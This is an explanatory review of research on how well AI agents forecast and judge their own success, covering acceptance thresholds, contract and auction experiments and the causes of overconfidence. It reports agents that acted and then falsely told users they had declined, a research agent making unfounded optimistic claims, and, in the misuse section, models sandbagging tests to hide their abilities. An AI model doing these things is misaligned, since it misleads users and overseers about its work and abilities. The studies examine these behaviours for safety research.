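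The two older models rated even their failed work highly, and their ratings had little correlation with the scores. Of the newer pair, GPT-5.6 Sol overrated itself by 7 points and Opus 5 underrated itself by 11 to 15. This does not establish that Opus 5 had overcome its predecessor's optimism, because two other things changed. Opus 5 scored 96.8% on average, so it could not have overrated itself by more than about 3 points. The older models also had to print a rating at the end of the task, based on their "own sense of effort", whereas the newer ones received a follow-up message asking how well they had done, which may itself suggest that something is wrong.

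Despite their modest average, the newer models could also greatly overrate failed work. On a project to rebuild the PHP interpreter, both judged that the work had gone badly but still rated it at around 70, when the actual scores were 7 and 14.5.

People overrate themselves too, but they can learn something from doing the task. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues asked 164 people and two chatbots to identify quick sketches of everyday words. After guessing five practice sketches and seeing the answers, participants predicted how many of the next 20 they would get right. They then guessed all 20 without feedback and estimated their score. Each chatbot did the task 30 times.

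| | Correct out of 20 | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

All three were too optimistic beforehand, and only the people's estimates became more accurate afterwards. Their estimates fell only slightly on average, but overestimates and underestimates cancel out in an average. The typical distance between a person's estimate and their actual score fell from 2.95 sketches to 2.36, a statistically significant improvement. ChatGPT's rose from 1.47 to 3.67, so it went from being more accurate than the people to less accurate.

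Although ChatGPT overestimated how many of its guesses were right, it was about as good as the people at telling which ones were right. Its confidence in individual guesses had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.79 for people.

Cash and colleagues tested the chatbots in May and June 2024 on a task that depends on vision, so the result may not carry over to current agents. Agents haven't consistently become more optimistic after finishing; the average estimate fell for two of the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, and it fell during web research as well. No comparable experiment has asked programmers and coding agents to judge their own finished repairs, so it is unknown whether people would judge theirs more accurately.

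## Deciding whether to accept a task

By the time an agent judges its finished work, the user has paid for the run, and a bad repair may already have done damage. An agent that forecasts its success before starting can prevent this expense and damage by declining tasks it expects to fail. How much harm a wrong forecast does depends on the stakes and on whether the agent acts on it.

### The acceptance rule

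Suppose a task pays a reward R for success and costs a penalty C for failure. An agent with a probability p of success can expect to earn

pR − (1 − p)C

while declining the task earns nothing. An agent that wants to maximize its expected profit should therefore accept when

p > C / (R + C)

To maximize its expected earnings, an agent should accept a task when its chance of success exceeds C/(R + C), where R is the reward for success and C is the penalty for failure. The threshold is 0.5 when the reward and penalty are equal, and 0.8 when the penalty is four times the reward. If each attempt also costs k in computing time, whatever the result, the threshold rises to (C + k)/(R + C). Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) use this rule in *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* to study how self-knowledge affects an agent's earnings.

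The rule leads to bad decisions when p is too high. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, completed 35% of its SWE-bench Pro tasks but forecast a 70% chance of success on average. If a task pays $1 for success and costs $1 for failure, an agent that forecasts a 70% chance of success calculates an expected gain of 40 cents from accepting. If its true chance is 35%, it will lose 30 cents on average.

Optimism changes the agent's decision only when the threshold for accepting lies between the true chance of success and the forecast. In this example, that happens when the penalty is between about 0.54 and 2.3 times the reward. With a smaller penalty, the agent would be right to accept anyway, and with a larger one, it would decline despite its optimism.

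The same reasoning gives the average profit over many tasks. Let f be the share of tasks that the agent can solve, a the share of those solvable tasks that it accepts, and b the share of unsolvable tasks that it accepts. Its average profit per task offered is

R · f · a − C · (1 − f) · b

With $1 stakes and an even mix of solvable and unsolvable tasks, this simplifies to 0.5(a − b). An agent that accepts 45 of 50 solvable tasks and 35 of 50 unsolvable ones earns $45 and loses $35, a profit of $10 over 100 tasks. That is 10 cents per task, which matches 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7). An agent that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn 50 cents per task, while one that accepted or declined every task would earn nothing.

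Barkan and colleagues applied the rule to models' forecasts for BigCodeBench problems, adjusting the mix of problems so that each model could solve half of them. GPT-4.1 was so optimistic that, with a threshold of 0.5, it would have accepted every problem and earned nothing. With a threshold of 0.97, chosen after seeing the results, it would have earned about 10 cents per problem from the same forecasts. In general, the models did better than chance only when the threshold allowed for their optimism.

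Even the adjusted threshold helped only when solvable and unsolvable problems were fairly balanced. If an agent can solve one task in ten, and a success earns as much as a failure loses, it must accept solvable tasks at more than nine times the rate of unsolvable ones to make a profit. An agent that can't tell them apart that well should decline everything. If it can solve nine tasks in ten, it can do almost as well by accepting everything as by choosing among them. A balanced mix is therefore a favourable setting for testing whether forecasts have any value.

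### Nine contracts in a row

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues told each model that it was a software contractor trying to maximize its profit, then offered it nine contracts, one after another, to accept or decline. Each contract was a BigCodeBench problem that paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code.

For each contract, the model stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the function and was told whether the code had passed the tests and what its total profit was. If it declined, it got no feedback on whether it would have succeeded. All earlier contracts, decisions, code and results stayed in the model's context.

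The researchers drew problems at random from the 271 that every model in the original line-up had solved and the 193 that none had. They built 512 sequences of nine problems, one for each of the 2⁹ possible arrangements of solvable and unsolvable problems. GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the researchers had built these sequences, so for each of these two models they replaced any problem that the model had unexpectedly solved or failed.

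Because of this design, half of the contracts at every position were solvable, and a run of successes or failures gave no clue about the next contract. A model could still learn from earlier results that it could not solve many of the contracts, that its forecasts had been too high, or that it tended to fail a particular kind of problem.

### Who learned from failure

All the models remained overconfident. On the ninth contract, their average forecasts were still above 50%, although half the contracts they had seen were unsolvable. But some models changed their decisions a great deal.

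Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts somewhat and became much more selective. By the fifth contract, it was accepting about half of what it was offered, the same share as an agent with perfect knowledge, and its profit had risen. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end of the sequence than at the start. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. More capable models tended to learn more from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

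The successful models earned more mostly because they accepted fewer contracts. Their AUROC rose only slightly, and Sonnet 3.5's did not improve. Several smaller models became worse at separating solvable problems from unsolvable ones.

An agent can earn more without getting better at telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones, because a stricter threshold for accepting contracts removes more bad contracts than good ones. The table shows this for an agent with a constant AUROC of 0.70, assuming that its forecasts for the two kinds of problem follow bell curves of equal width.

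| Contracts accepted | Solvable ones accepted | Unsolvable ones accepted | Average profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | $0.00 |
| 94% | 98% | 90% | $0.04 |
| 50% | 64% | 36% | $0.14 |
| 20% | 30% | 10% | $0.10 |

Reducing the share of contracts the agent accepts from 94% to 50% more than triples its profit. Reducing it further lowers profit, because the agent then declines too many contracts it could have completed. An agent that flipped a coin would also accept half of the contracts but earn nothing, so the acceptance rate alone doesn't show good judgement.

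A forecaster that firmly believes in its own ability could reasonably remain somewhat optimistic after eight contracts. Suppose it initially expects to succeed 90% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if it had already succeeded in nine of ten attempts. If it then accepts eight contracts and fails four, its estimate should fall to 13/18, or 72%. A forecast above 50% on the ninth contract is therefore weak evidence of a failure to learn. GPT-4.1's nearly constant forecasts are stronger evidence, because even a confident forecaster should have lowered its estimate noticeably.

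The models that became cautious also had less to learn from, because each contract they declined was a lost chance to get evidence that they were being too strict. This risk was small in the experiment because all the models were still too optimistic, but over a longer sequence, an agent that became too pessimistic could keep declining solvable work without ever seeing its mistake.

### How far the contract results apply

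The choice of problems made the decisions easier than they would be in ordinary work. Barkan and colleagues left out every problem that some models solved and others failed, which removed many of the borderline cases. The solvable problems were also almost the same for every model, so a model could choose well by judging how difficult a problem was for language models in general, without knowing its own particular strengths.

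The instructions also encouraged caution. The model read that some contracts were very challenging, that it should decline any contract it wasn't confident about, and that past failures on accepted contracts meant it had been overconfident. After every contract, it read another reminder to reflect on past results. The initial instructions can't explain why a model changed between the first and ninth contracts, but the repeated reminders might have contributed. Testing the models with the results but no advice would show how much they learn from the results alone.

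Barkan and colleagues again switched off hidden reasoning, but this time the question specified a single attempt without written reasoning, so models that normally reason had less reason to misjudge the conditions. An agent in real use could think through its past failures before accepting a new task, and the experiment does not measure how much that would help. Barkan and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with longer tasks that a model can't finish in its hidden reasoning.

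*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which each model chose either to answer a question itself or to delegate it. Every model chose to answer more often than it was right. This doesn't prove overconfidence, because a model with a 70% chance of being right on every question might sensibly answer them all and get 30% wrong. Equal rates wouldn't prove good self-knowledge either, since a model could delegate the right number of questions but choose the wrong ones.

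### Testing whether the decisions were rational

A bad decision can come from a wrong forecast or from failing to act on the forecast. Barkan and colleagues tried to separate these causes by checking whether the models' decisions made sense given their stated probabilities.

A rational agent should accept a contract only when its forecast chance of success is above some threshold. The threshold can depend on how much money the agent already has, so Barkan and colleagues grouped the decisions by the model's total profit at the time, from −$8 to +$8. Within each group, they found the threshold that best reproduced the model's decisions. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of each model's decisions.

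They then used the thresholds to work out how much each model seemed to value money. In economics, a utility function u(w) gives the value an agent places on having wealth w. When its forecast equals its threshold t at that wealth, the agent is indifferent between declining and keeping w, or accepting and ending up with either w + 1 or w − 1. Therefore

u(w) = t · u(w + 1) + (1 − t) · u(w − 1)

The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so one can set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. Suppose the agent's threshold is 0.6 when it has no profit or loss. The equation becomes

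0 = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × u(−1)

which gives u(−1) = −1.5. Losing a dollar lowers the agent's utility 1.5 times as much as gaining a dollar raises it, so the agent is risk averse. Someone who cared only about expected profit would have a threshold of 0.5 and a u(−1) of −1.

The equation gives the remaining values one at a time. If the threshold is also 0.6 at a wealth of $1, then u(2) = 1.67, so the second dollar is worth only two-thirds as much as the first. Each model's actual thresholds produced a utility function that rose with wealth, as expected for an agent that prefers more money. All the models were risk averse at every level of wealth. Most became less risk averse once their losses exceeded $2, much as people tend to take more risks when behind.

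Risk aversion also helps explain the large changes in acceptance. Suppose an agent accepts a contract only if it forecasts at least a 0.8 chance of success, and its forecasts for most contracts are about 0.85. If failures lower those forecasts to 0.78, it will decline most of the contracts it used to accept, even though its forecasts have fallen by only about 7 percentage points and are still too high on average.

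Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decided approximately rationally and that their inflated forecasts caused the poor results. The evidence that the models' decisions were consistent with their forecasts is good, but parts of the test were easy to pass. If a model accepts 95% of contracts, a threshold near zero will predict 95% of its decisions, even if its forecasts don't influence them. The models also wrote the forecast and the decision in the same reply, with the forecast first, which makes agreement more likely.

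Some thresholds are based on very little data. A model could reach a profit of $8 only by accepting and completing eight contracts in a row, and only two of the 512 sequences start with eight solvable contracts. The thresholds near zero profit are much better supported.

The apparent risk aversion has other possible explanations. The instruction to decline contracts when not confident would raise the threshold even for an agent maximizing expected profit. A model might also discount its own stated probabilities. If it treated a stated 80% as an even chance, it would set its threshold at 80% without being risk averse. The test can't distinguish these cases because it treats the stated probability as the model's real belief.

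### What happens when the penalty changes

The contracts all had the same $1 stakes, so the experiment couldn't show whether models become more cautious when the penalty for failure is larger. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three sets of questions, ranging from school mathematics to Humanity's Last Exam. A correct answer earned 1 point, declining to answer earned 0, and a wrong answer incurred a penalty that the researchers varied from 0.1 to 100 points. Under the acceptance rule, the confidence needed to answer rises from 0.09 to 0.99 over that range.

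The models kept answering almost every question, and their stated confidence barely changed. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of at least 10 points, the ten models followed the rule on 12% to 62% of questions. GPT-5-nano's confidence averaged 51%, well below the 91% or more it needed to answer, but it followed the rule only 19% of the time.

A simple program that applied the rule to the models' stated confidence would have avoided much of the loss. GPT-5-nano's average score, scaled to allow for the different penalties, would have risen from −0.69 to almost zero. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding had almost no effect.

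These results are compatible with the consistent thresholds Barkan and colleagues found. A model can have a stable threshold for a familiar bet and still fail to raise it when the penalty grows. The tasks also differed. The contractors received results after each piece of work, while the models in the later experiment answered separate questions. Nobody seems to have repeated the contract experiment with varying penalties, which would be the most direct test of whether coding agents respond to the stakes. Until someone does, a user who can set the threshold outside the model has good reason to do so.

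### Missing ability, unclear requests and unsafe requests

An agent may have good reasons to decline a task other than a low chance of success. For example, if a user asks it to send a patient's record without saying which patient, the agent may be able to send a record but could send the wrong one.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several reasons to decline a task, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. One task in each pair is safe to carry out. The other is the same except for a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail or a broken tool. An agent passes the pair only if it acts on the safe task and explicitly refuses or asks for clarification on the other, so it can't pass by always acting or always refusing. An agent choosing at random would pass at most 25% of pairs.

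Across 17 models, results varied with the reason for declining:

| Reason to decline | Example | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary tool is missing or broken | Convert a file to a format that no tool can write | 61% |
| The action carries serious consequences | Post the user's salary details in a company channel | 46% |
| Information is missing, ambiguous or inconsistent | Send a patient's record without naming the patient | 40% |
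| The instructions contradict each other | Book a flight from Paris on the day the user travels there | 33% |

The agents were therefore better at recognizing that they couldn't do a task than at recognizing that they shouldn't. Here, the tasks they couldn't do were ones for which they lacked a tool, and an agent can often discover that by reading a list of its tools or an error message. It can't learn in the same way that a repair is too difficult for it. The 61% figure is thus consistent with the poor success forecasts on coding tasks, where success depends on skill.

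A threshold on the success forecast would also give little protection against unclear or unsafe requests. An agent might correctly forecast a 95% chance of posting the salary details, and under the acceptance rule it would go ahead unless someone had included the harm to the user in the penalty. An agent needs separate checks on what the user wants and what harm the action could do.

Agents acted correctly on 80.6% of the safe tasks but declined correctly on only 59.1% of the others. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same result and was the only model that did better at declining than at acting. Each model attempted each task once, and the margin of error for a model's overall result is about 5.5 points, so small differences between models mean little.

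Being good at a task did not help an agent recognize when to decline its altered version. Within each model, success on the original task and success on the altered version had an average correlation of −0.10. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at declining than older ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at declining.

Agents often had the information they needed to decline. When the problem became visible only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen the evidence in a tool's output. Some agents acted before they checked. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of all tasks that agents should have declined, the agent carried out the action or delivered the answer and then told the user it had declined.

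Agents were no more likely to decline tasks that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, than tasks that only required a report. This is consistent with the weak response to penalties in question answering. A separate test in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) found that an agent can recognize a problem without responding well to it. On terminal tasks that an obstacle made impossible, a baseline agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 cases, but its whole response met a strict standard in only 26.

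### Bidding for work

Agents that compete for tasks need to set a price as well as decide whether to take part. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, asked six models to forecast their success and token use on 93 Python repair tasks from SWE-bench Lite. They converted each forecast into the payment at which the agent would expect to break even:

bid = (token cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p

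In each simulated auction, one agent bid against a price limit drawn at random between $0 and $1, and it won if its bid was below the limit. A winning agent received the limit as payment if it succeeded and paid a $2 penalty if it failed.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both completed 80.6% of the tasks, but Gemini won far more of the work because its forecasts were higher. On average, Gemini forecast a 92.9% chance of success and won 84.6% of its auctions, while GPT-5.2 forecast 63.2% and won 5.4%. Even with no token costs, an agent with a forecast below two-thirds needs more than $1 to break even, so it cannot win.

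Five of the six models underestimated their success rates, whereas in other coding work models were too optimistic before starting. The tasks were fairly easy for them, with success rates between 75% and 81%. The wording of the question may also have misled them, because it asked about completing the task "correctly in one attempt" when the agents could run tests and revise their code during that attempt.

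When Fradkin and Krishnan used a weaker setup without those tools, GPT-5.2 completed 48% of a subset of 50 tasks, even with a second try at those it failed, compared with 74% of the same tasks in the stronger setup. A forecast of 63% would be too high for the weaker setup and too low for the stronger one.

The auction also shows that pessimism can reduce an agent's earnings. According to the published figures, Gemini earned 30 cents per task and GPT-5.2 earned less than a cent. But these figures seem to leave out the $2 penalty for failed work. Gemini failed 19.4% of the tasks. If it won those as often as the others, the penalties would cost it about 33 cents per task and its successes could bring in no more than about 40 cents, leaving at most about 7 cents.

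With the penalty included and token costs ignored, an agent that completes 80.6% of its tasks would earn about 11 cents per task if it always forecast that rate, about 6 cents if it always forecast 92.9%, and nothing if it always forecast 63.2%. Gemini's overconfidence would therefore reduce profit, but GPT-5.2's underconfidence would reduce it more.

The forecasts improved when Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model a summary of its success rate and average forecast on the other tasks, with separate figures for the same code repository where they had enough data. The mean forecast across the six models rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to their average success rate of 79.0%. But the forecasts still scored slightly worse than a constant forecast of the success rate, and average profit by the published measure fell from 8.5 to 8.2 cents. As in the contract experiment, past results helped the models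 correct the overall level of their forecasts more than they helped them identify which tasks would fail.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a market in which agents spend each round either bidding for jobs or training in a skill. Nobody can see an agent's true skill levels, including the agent itself, but its reputation, which depends on its past work, is public. The platform chooses between bids based on price and reputation, and an agent can win up to three jobs per round.

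Eight language models competed for 100 rounds alongside two simple programs with fixed strategies. Most of the models earned more than the programs. The leading model, GPT-OSS-120B, won 15% of the market with low bids, while Llama 4 Maverick never trained and won only 3.7%.

Chiu and colleagues then had a language model rate the written reasoning behind 1,600 ten-round stretches of play. One rating measured how well an agent reasoned about the gap between its reputation and its real competitiveness, for example by noticing that it kept losing bids despite a good score. This rating correlated with the agent's earnings at 0.744, compared with 0.643 for reasoning about rivals and 0.697 for planning ahead. Better self-assessment may not have caused the higher earnings, since winning agents may have had more useful results to reason about.

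The prompting experiments are better evidence of cause. Agents running on GPT-5 won an average market share of 14.3% when their instructions told them to assess their skills, study their rivals and plan ahead, compared with 9.7% and 9.3% under two standard prompts. In a separate test of different combinations of these three parts, prompts that included self-assessment averaged a 14.8% share, compared with 10.2% for those without it. A prompt with the same structure as the full one but no hints about the market also beat a standard prompt, by 6.2% to 4.3%, so the hints don't explain all of the full prompt's improvement.

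In the main experiments, the simulation generated the quality of an agent's work from an assigned skill number, so agents were estimating this hidden number from feedback, not predicting whether they could write a particular program. Each job paid a fixed fee regardless of quality, so poor work hurt an agent only through its reputation. The market is less demanding than the contracts in one respect, because an agent faces no immediate penalty for accepting a job beyond its ability.

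The agents shifted from work to training when jobs paid less. During simulated recessions, when budgets fell to $1 and few jobs were available, agents with the full prompt trained in 25.3% of rounds, compared with 8.9% at other times. Agents with one of the standard prompts trained in 14.0%, compared with 2.3% at other times. By contrast, the models that Wang and colleagues tested did not answer less often when the penalty for mistakes rose.

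### Misuse and misalignment

In ordinary use, an overconfident agent is more likely to cause serious failures because it takes on work that it should leave to a person or a better tool, and it may damage something in the attempt. Barkan and colleagues point out that overconfidence also limits what an agent could achieve for a malicious user, or in pursuit of goals its developers never intended. Harmful plans often depend on avoiding detection, and an agent that can't tell which actions it can carry out is more likely to fail and be noticed.

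The limitation could also expose an agent that deliberately performs badly on a test to hide its abilities. If the agent aims for a particular score but overestimates how many of the remaining questions it can answer, it will score below its target. Barkan and colleagues expect current models would often miss by enough for evaluators to notice.

This protection could weaken quickly where it depends only on overconfidence. A user who knows an agent's record can raise the confidence threshold for acting, and the Claude Sonnet models became more selective after only a few failures. Poor discrimination is a more lasting obstacle, because raising the threshold doesn't help an agent separate a task it will fail from one it will complete if it rates both equally. BigCodeBench covers ordinary Python programming, so these experiments don't measure how well agents predict their success at dangerous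 tasks. Barkan and colleagues recommend testing that separately and repeating the tests as new models appear.

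## Why the stated numbers run high

Researchers have proposed several causes for agents' high forecasts, and more than one may contribute. Some of the evidence comes from agents, but much comes from models answering single questions without tools or a long series of steps.

| Proposed cause | What it predicts | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests reject correct work | The gap disappears where grading is reliable | Agents |
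| Preference training favours confidence | Stated confidence rises after this training | Single answers |
| Training data leave out failures | Training on failures lowers forecasts | No direct test |
| Tools return misleading evidence | Confidence in wrong answers depends on the tool | Small agents |
| Models favour their own work | A model overrates its own repairs more than another model's | Agents, on 25 tasks |
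| Models express an internal signal badly | Activations predict success better than stated numbers do | Mostly single answers |

### Tests that reject correct work

If the tests reject correct repairs, an agent's justified forecast of success looks too high. While preparing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had reviewers examine a sample of tasks from the original SWE-bench. According to Zeng and colleagues, the reviewers flagged 61.1% of these tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for unclear descriptions.

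The 61.1% figure describes the tasks before OpenAI filtered them, so it doesn't apply to Verified. It also counts tasks whose tests could reject a correct repair, even if they don't always do so. For example, a test that expects a particular function name rejects a correct repair only if it uses another name. However, the filtering was incomplete, and the later audit found serious flaws in tasks that make up about 16% of Verified.

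Suppose an agent correctly completes a share s of its tasks, and the tests reject a share x of that correct work. Its recorded success rate is then

s(1 − x)

On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts of its own success averaged 70%, but its repairs passed the tests 35% of the time. The average forecast would be right only if the tests rejected half of its correct repairs. They would have to reject 58% of Claude Opus 4.5's correct repairs and 78% of Gemini 3 Pro's for those models' average forecasts to be right.

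Faults on that scale are unlikely. OpenAI judged almost 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tests to be broken. If those tests rejected all correct work, and the agent was as good at those tasks as at the rest, x would be 0.3. GPT-5.2-Codex would actually have completed 50% of the tasks, and its gap would be 20 points instead of 35. The gap would shrink to about 5 points, as in the more extreme case described earlier, only if the agent had solved every task with a broken test. On SWE-bench Verified, where x would be about 0.16, the same forecast and recorded success rate would give a gap of 28 points.

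Even 0.3 is probably too high for SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If almost 30% of those tasks have broken tests, the best model must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. It may have passed some of them by remembering the official fix, which satisfies tests that reject other correct solutions.

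Agents are also overconfident on tasks that aren't graded by hidden tests. Li and colleagues graded web research agents against short answer keys, and the agents were 34 points too confident when they finished. Faulty tests inflate the gaps on coding tasks, perhaps by 15 points in the worst realistic case, but they don't explain why agents are overconfident in general.

### Training that favours confidence

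Developers usually refine a language model with preference training. People choose the better of two answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident answers, the language model will learn to sound confident whether or not it is right.

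Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models for this bias. They took pairs of better and worse answers and added a random confidence score to each. When they compared two copies of the same answer, one with a score of 7 to 10 and the other with 0 to 3, the reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, for both the better and the worse answers.

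Two language models answered multiple-choice questions before and after preference training. Their confidence was spread across the scale before training and was mostly near the top afterwards.

The best evidence that the bias causes overconfidence comes from changing the reward model. Leng and colleagues trained it to reward high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones, then used it to train an 8-billion-parameter language model. On school mathematics problems, the expected calibration error was 6.44 points lower than after ordinary preference training, and accuracy was 2.73 points higher. As a control, they asked for confidence scores during training but kept the ordinary reward model, and the resulting model was less well calibrated.

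The bias may be mainly against expressions of doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. The human raters who produced the preference data didn't favour added certainty either, but they tended to reject hedged answers. A model trained on such choices would learn to leave out its doubts. A number is not the same as a hedge, though, so it is less clear whether the model would also learn to write 80% instead of 40%.

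The evidence on how preference training affects stated numbers is mixed. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, cites an earlier study in which models' stated numbers became better calibrated after preference training, even though their token probabilities became worse. This contradicts the before-and-after comparison by Leng and colleagues, so the effect may depend on the model or the training method. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models' ability to assess themselves, concludes that how later training affects this ability remains unclear.

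The review also describes a bias from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Some numbers appear far more often than others in that text, so a model may favour common percentages regardless of the task. This could explain why the customer-service agent described earlier kept stating 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00.

A constant upward bias doesn't explain all the results from agents. GPT-5.2 forecast 63% success on repair tasks and completed 81% of them, while the related GPT-5.2-Codex forecast 70% on harder tasks and completed 35%. The questions and working conditions differed, but the forecasts were much closer together than the success rates. This would happen if the models tended to forecast about two-thirds whatever the task. Nobody appears to have compared an agent's forecasts before and after preference training, which would show how much this training adds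 to its overconfidence.

Developers may also train agents on too few failures. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) reports that agent training pipelines routinely discard failed runs. GPT-4o completed only 14% to 20% of the tasks in WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks. At the upper rate, a pipeline that collected 100 runs and kept only the successes would train the next model on 20 successful runs and no failures. A model that learned to forecast its own success from those runs would have no basis for predicting failure.

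Ding proposes reusing failed runs by finding a different goal that each run did achieve and relabelling the run as a success at that goal. This recovers useful training material, but each relabelled run still ends in success. Researchers could test whether missing failures cause optimism by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with failed runs labelled as failures and one without them, and comparing their forecasts. Reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalizes a model's own attempts, does use failed runs, making the actions in them less likely. But ordinary task rewards don't train the model to state how often it fails.

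### Evidence that looks better than it is

An agent can become overconfident because its tools return results that seem to support its answer. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model answered factual questions with or without a tool that searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and mathematics problems with or without a tool that ran Python code. In a third condition, reinforcement learning had taught the model to use the tool.

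To compare the conditions fairly, Xuan and colleagues looked only at questions the model got wrong in all three. The table shows its average confidence in those answers.

| Tool | Question set | No tool | Tool, by prompting | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Natural Questions | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Search | HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Code | AIME 2024 | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
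| Code | AIME 2025 | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| Code | MATH-500 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Using search raised confidence in wrong answers, while using code lowered it. The differences between the first and last conditions were statistically significant. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns some text, relevant or not. The agent may then assume that searching was enough of a check, or mistake a passage that shares words with the question for one that supports its answer.

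The experiment doesn't test that mechanism directly. It paired search with factual questions and code with mathematics, so the difference might come partly from the subject rather than the tool. The model's confidence in wrong mathematics answers was already about 0.97 without a tool, which left almost no room for code to raise it. A clearer test would vary the search results for the same question and compare how much irrelevant and useful passages raise confidence.

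Trouble using the code tool might also have lowered the model's confidence. With prompting alone, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 63.4% to 48.6% when it used the tool, perhaps because its programs often failed. But after training, accuracy rose to 77.0% while confidence in wrong answers fell further, so trouble with the tool can't fully explain the lower confidence.

Code reduced overconfidence but came nowhere near eliminating it. The trained model still gave its wrong answers an average confidence of 0.87 to 0.89, and its expected calibration error on the AIME 2024 math contest was 0.69.

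The pattern may not hold for larger agents. The web research agents that Li and colleagues tested became less confident as they searched, and the Claude Sonnet models became more confident on repairs even though they could run code. Xuan and colleagues note that their results cover only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

Running its code can also make an agent overconfident. A program that runs without errors can still do the wrong thing, and Zeng and colleagues found that tests an agent writes itself can confirm its misreading of the task. This overconfidence should be greatest where the agent has no independent standard to check against.

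Research agents show a similar habit. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent trying to improve a reinforcement learning method. After changing its code, the agent wrote that returns "should improve substantially", but they stayed near zero. It later called its pipeline strong when the average return was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the method it was meant to beat. The agent made each optimistic statement after changing code or launching a new job, before any results came in. When results were poor, agents tended to blame their settings or too little training time and kept the same approach. These are selected examples without stated probabilities, so they illustrate the explanation but can't show how much of the gap it accounts for.

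Xuan and colleagues then tried to train search agents to be less overconfident by rewarding accurate confidence as well as correct answers. One version of the reward was 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it cut calibration error on Natural Questions from 0.528 to 0.091, but the model's accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. An answer given with zero confidence earns 0 whether it is correct or wrong, so a model can avoid any penalty for wrong answers by stating zero confidence.

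Their own version keeps the rewards for correct and wrong answers apart. With q as the stated confidence, the rewards are

correct answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)

wrong answer: −β₂q²

where β₁ and β₂ set the weight on confidence. A correct answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. For an answer with a true chance p of being correct, the best confidence to state is

q = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p))

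This equals p only when the two weights are equal. If β₂ were twice β₁, the model would do best by stating 33% for a 50% chance.

With this reward, accuracy on Natural Questions was 45.5% and the calibration error was 0.303. On a set of factual questions that the model had not trained on, the error fell from 0.610 to 0.192. AUROC on Natural Questions rose from 0.600 to 0.699, so the agent also became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Search agents can therefore be trained to be less overconfident. This doesn't prove that search caused the problem, because a reward for accurate confidence should reduce overconfidence from any source. For the mathematics agents, the same training cut the calibration error from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but only from 0.69 to 0.57 on AIME 2024.

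### Favouring one's own work

Language models sometimes prefer their own writing to that of other models. If this preference causes agents' overconfidence, a model should rate its own repairs too highly but judge another model's repairs more accurately. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks by having GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro review their own and each other's repairs.

| Reviewer | Average rating of GPT's repairs | Average rating of Gemini's repairs |
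|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.72 |

GPT rated its own repairs 23 points higher than Gemini's, a statistically significant difference. Gemini, however, rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own.

Kaddour and colleagues interpret GPT's ratings as self-preference, but both reviewers may have found GPT's repairs better. GPT rated its own repairs about 23 points higher than Gemini's, and Gemini also rated GPT's repairs higher, by about 19 points. Each gap is within about 2 points of the 21-point average, so self-preference would explain only about 2 points. GPT's repairs also deserved higher ratings, since it completed 35% of the full set of 100 tasks and Gemini completed 22%. With only 25 tasks, the data can't rule out moderate self-preference, but they provide little evidence for it.

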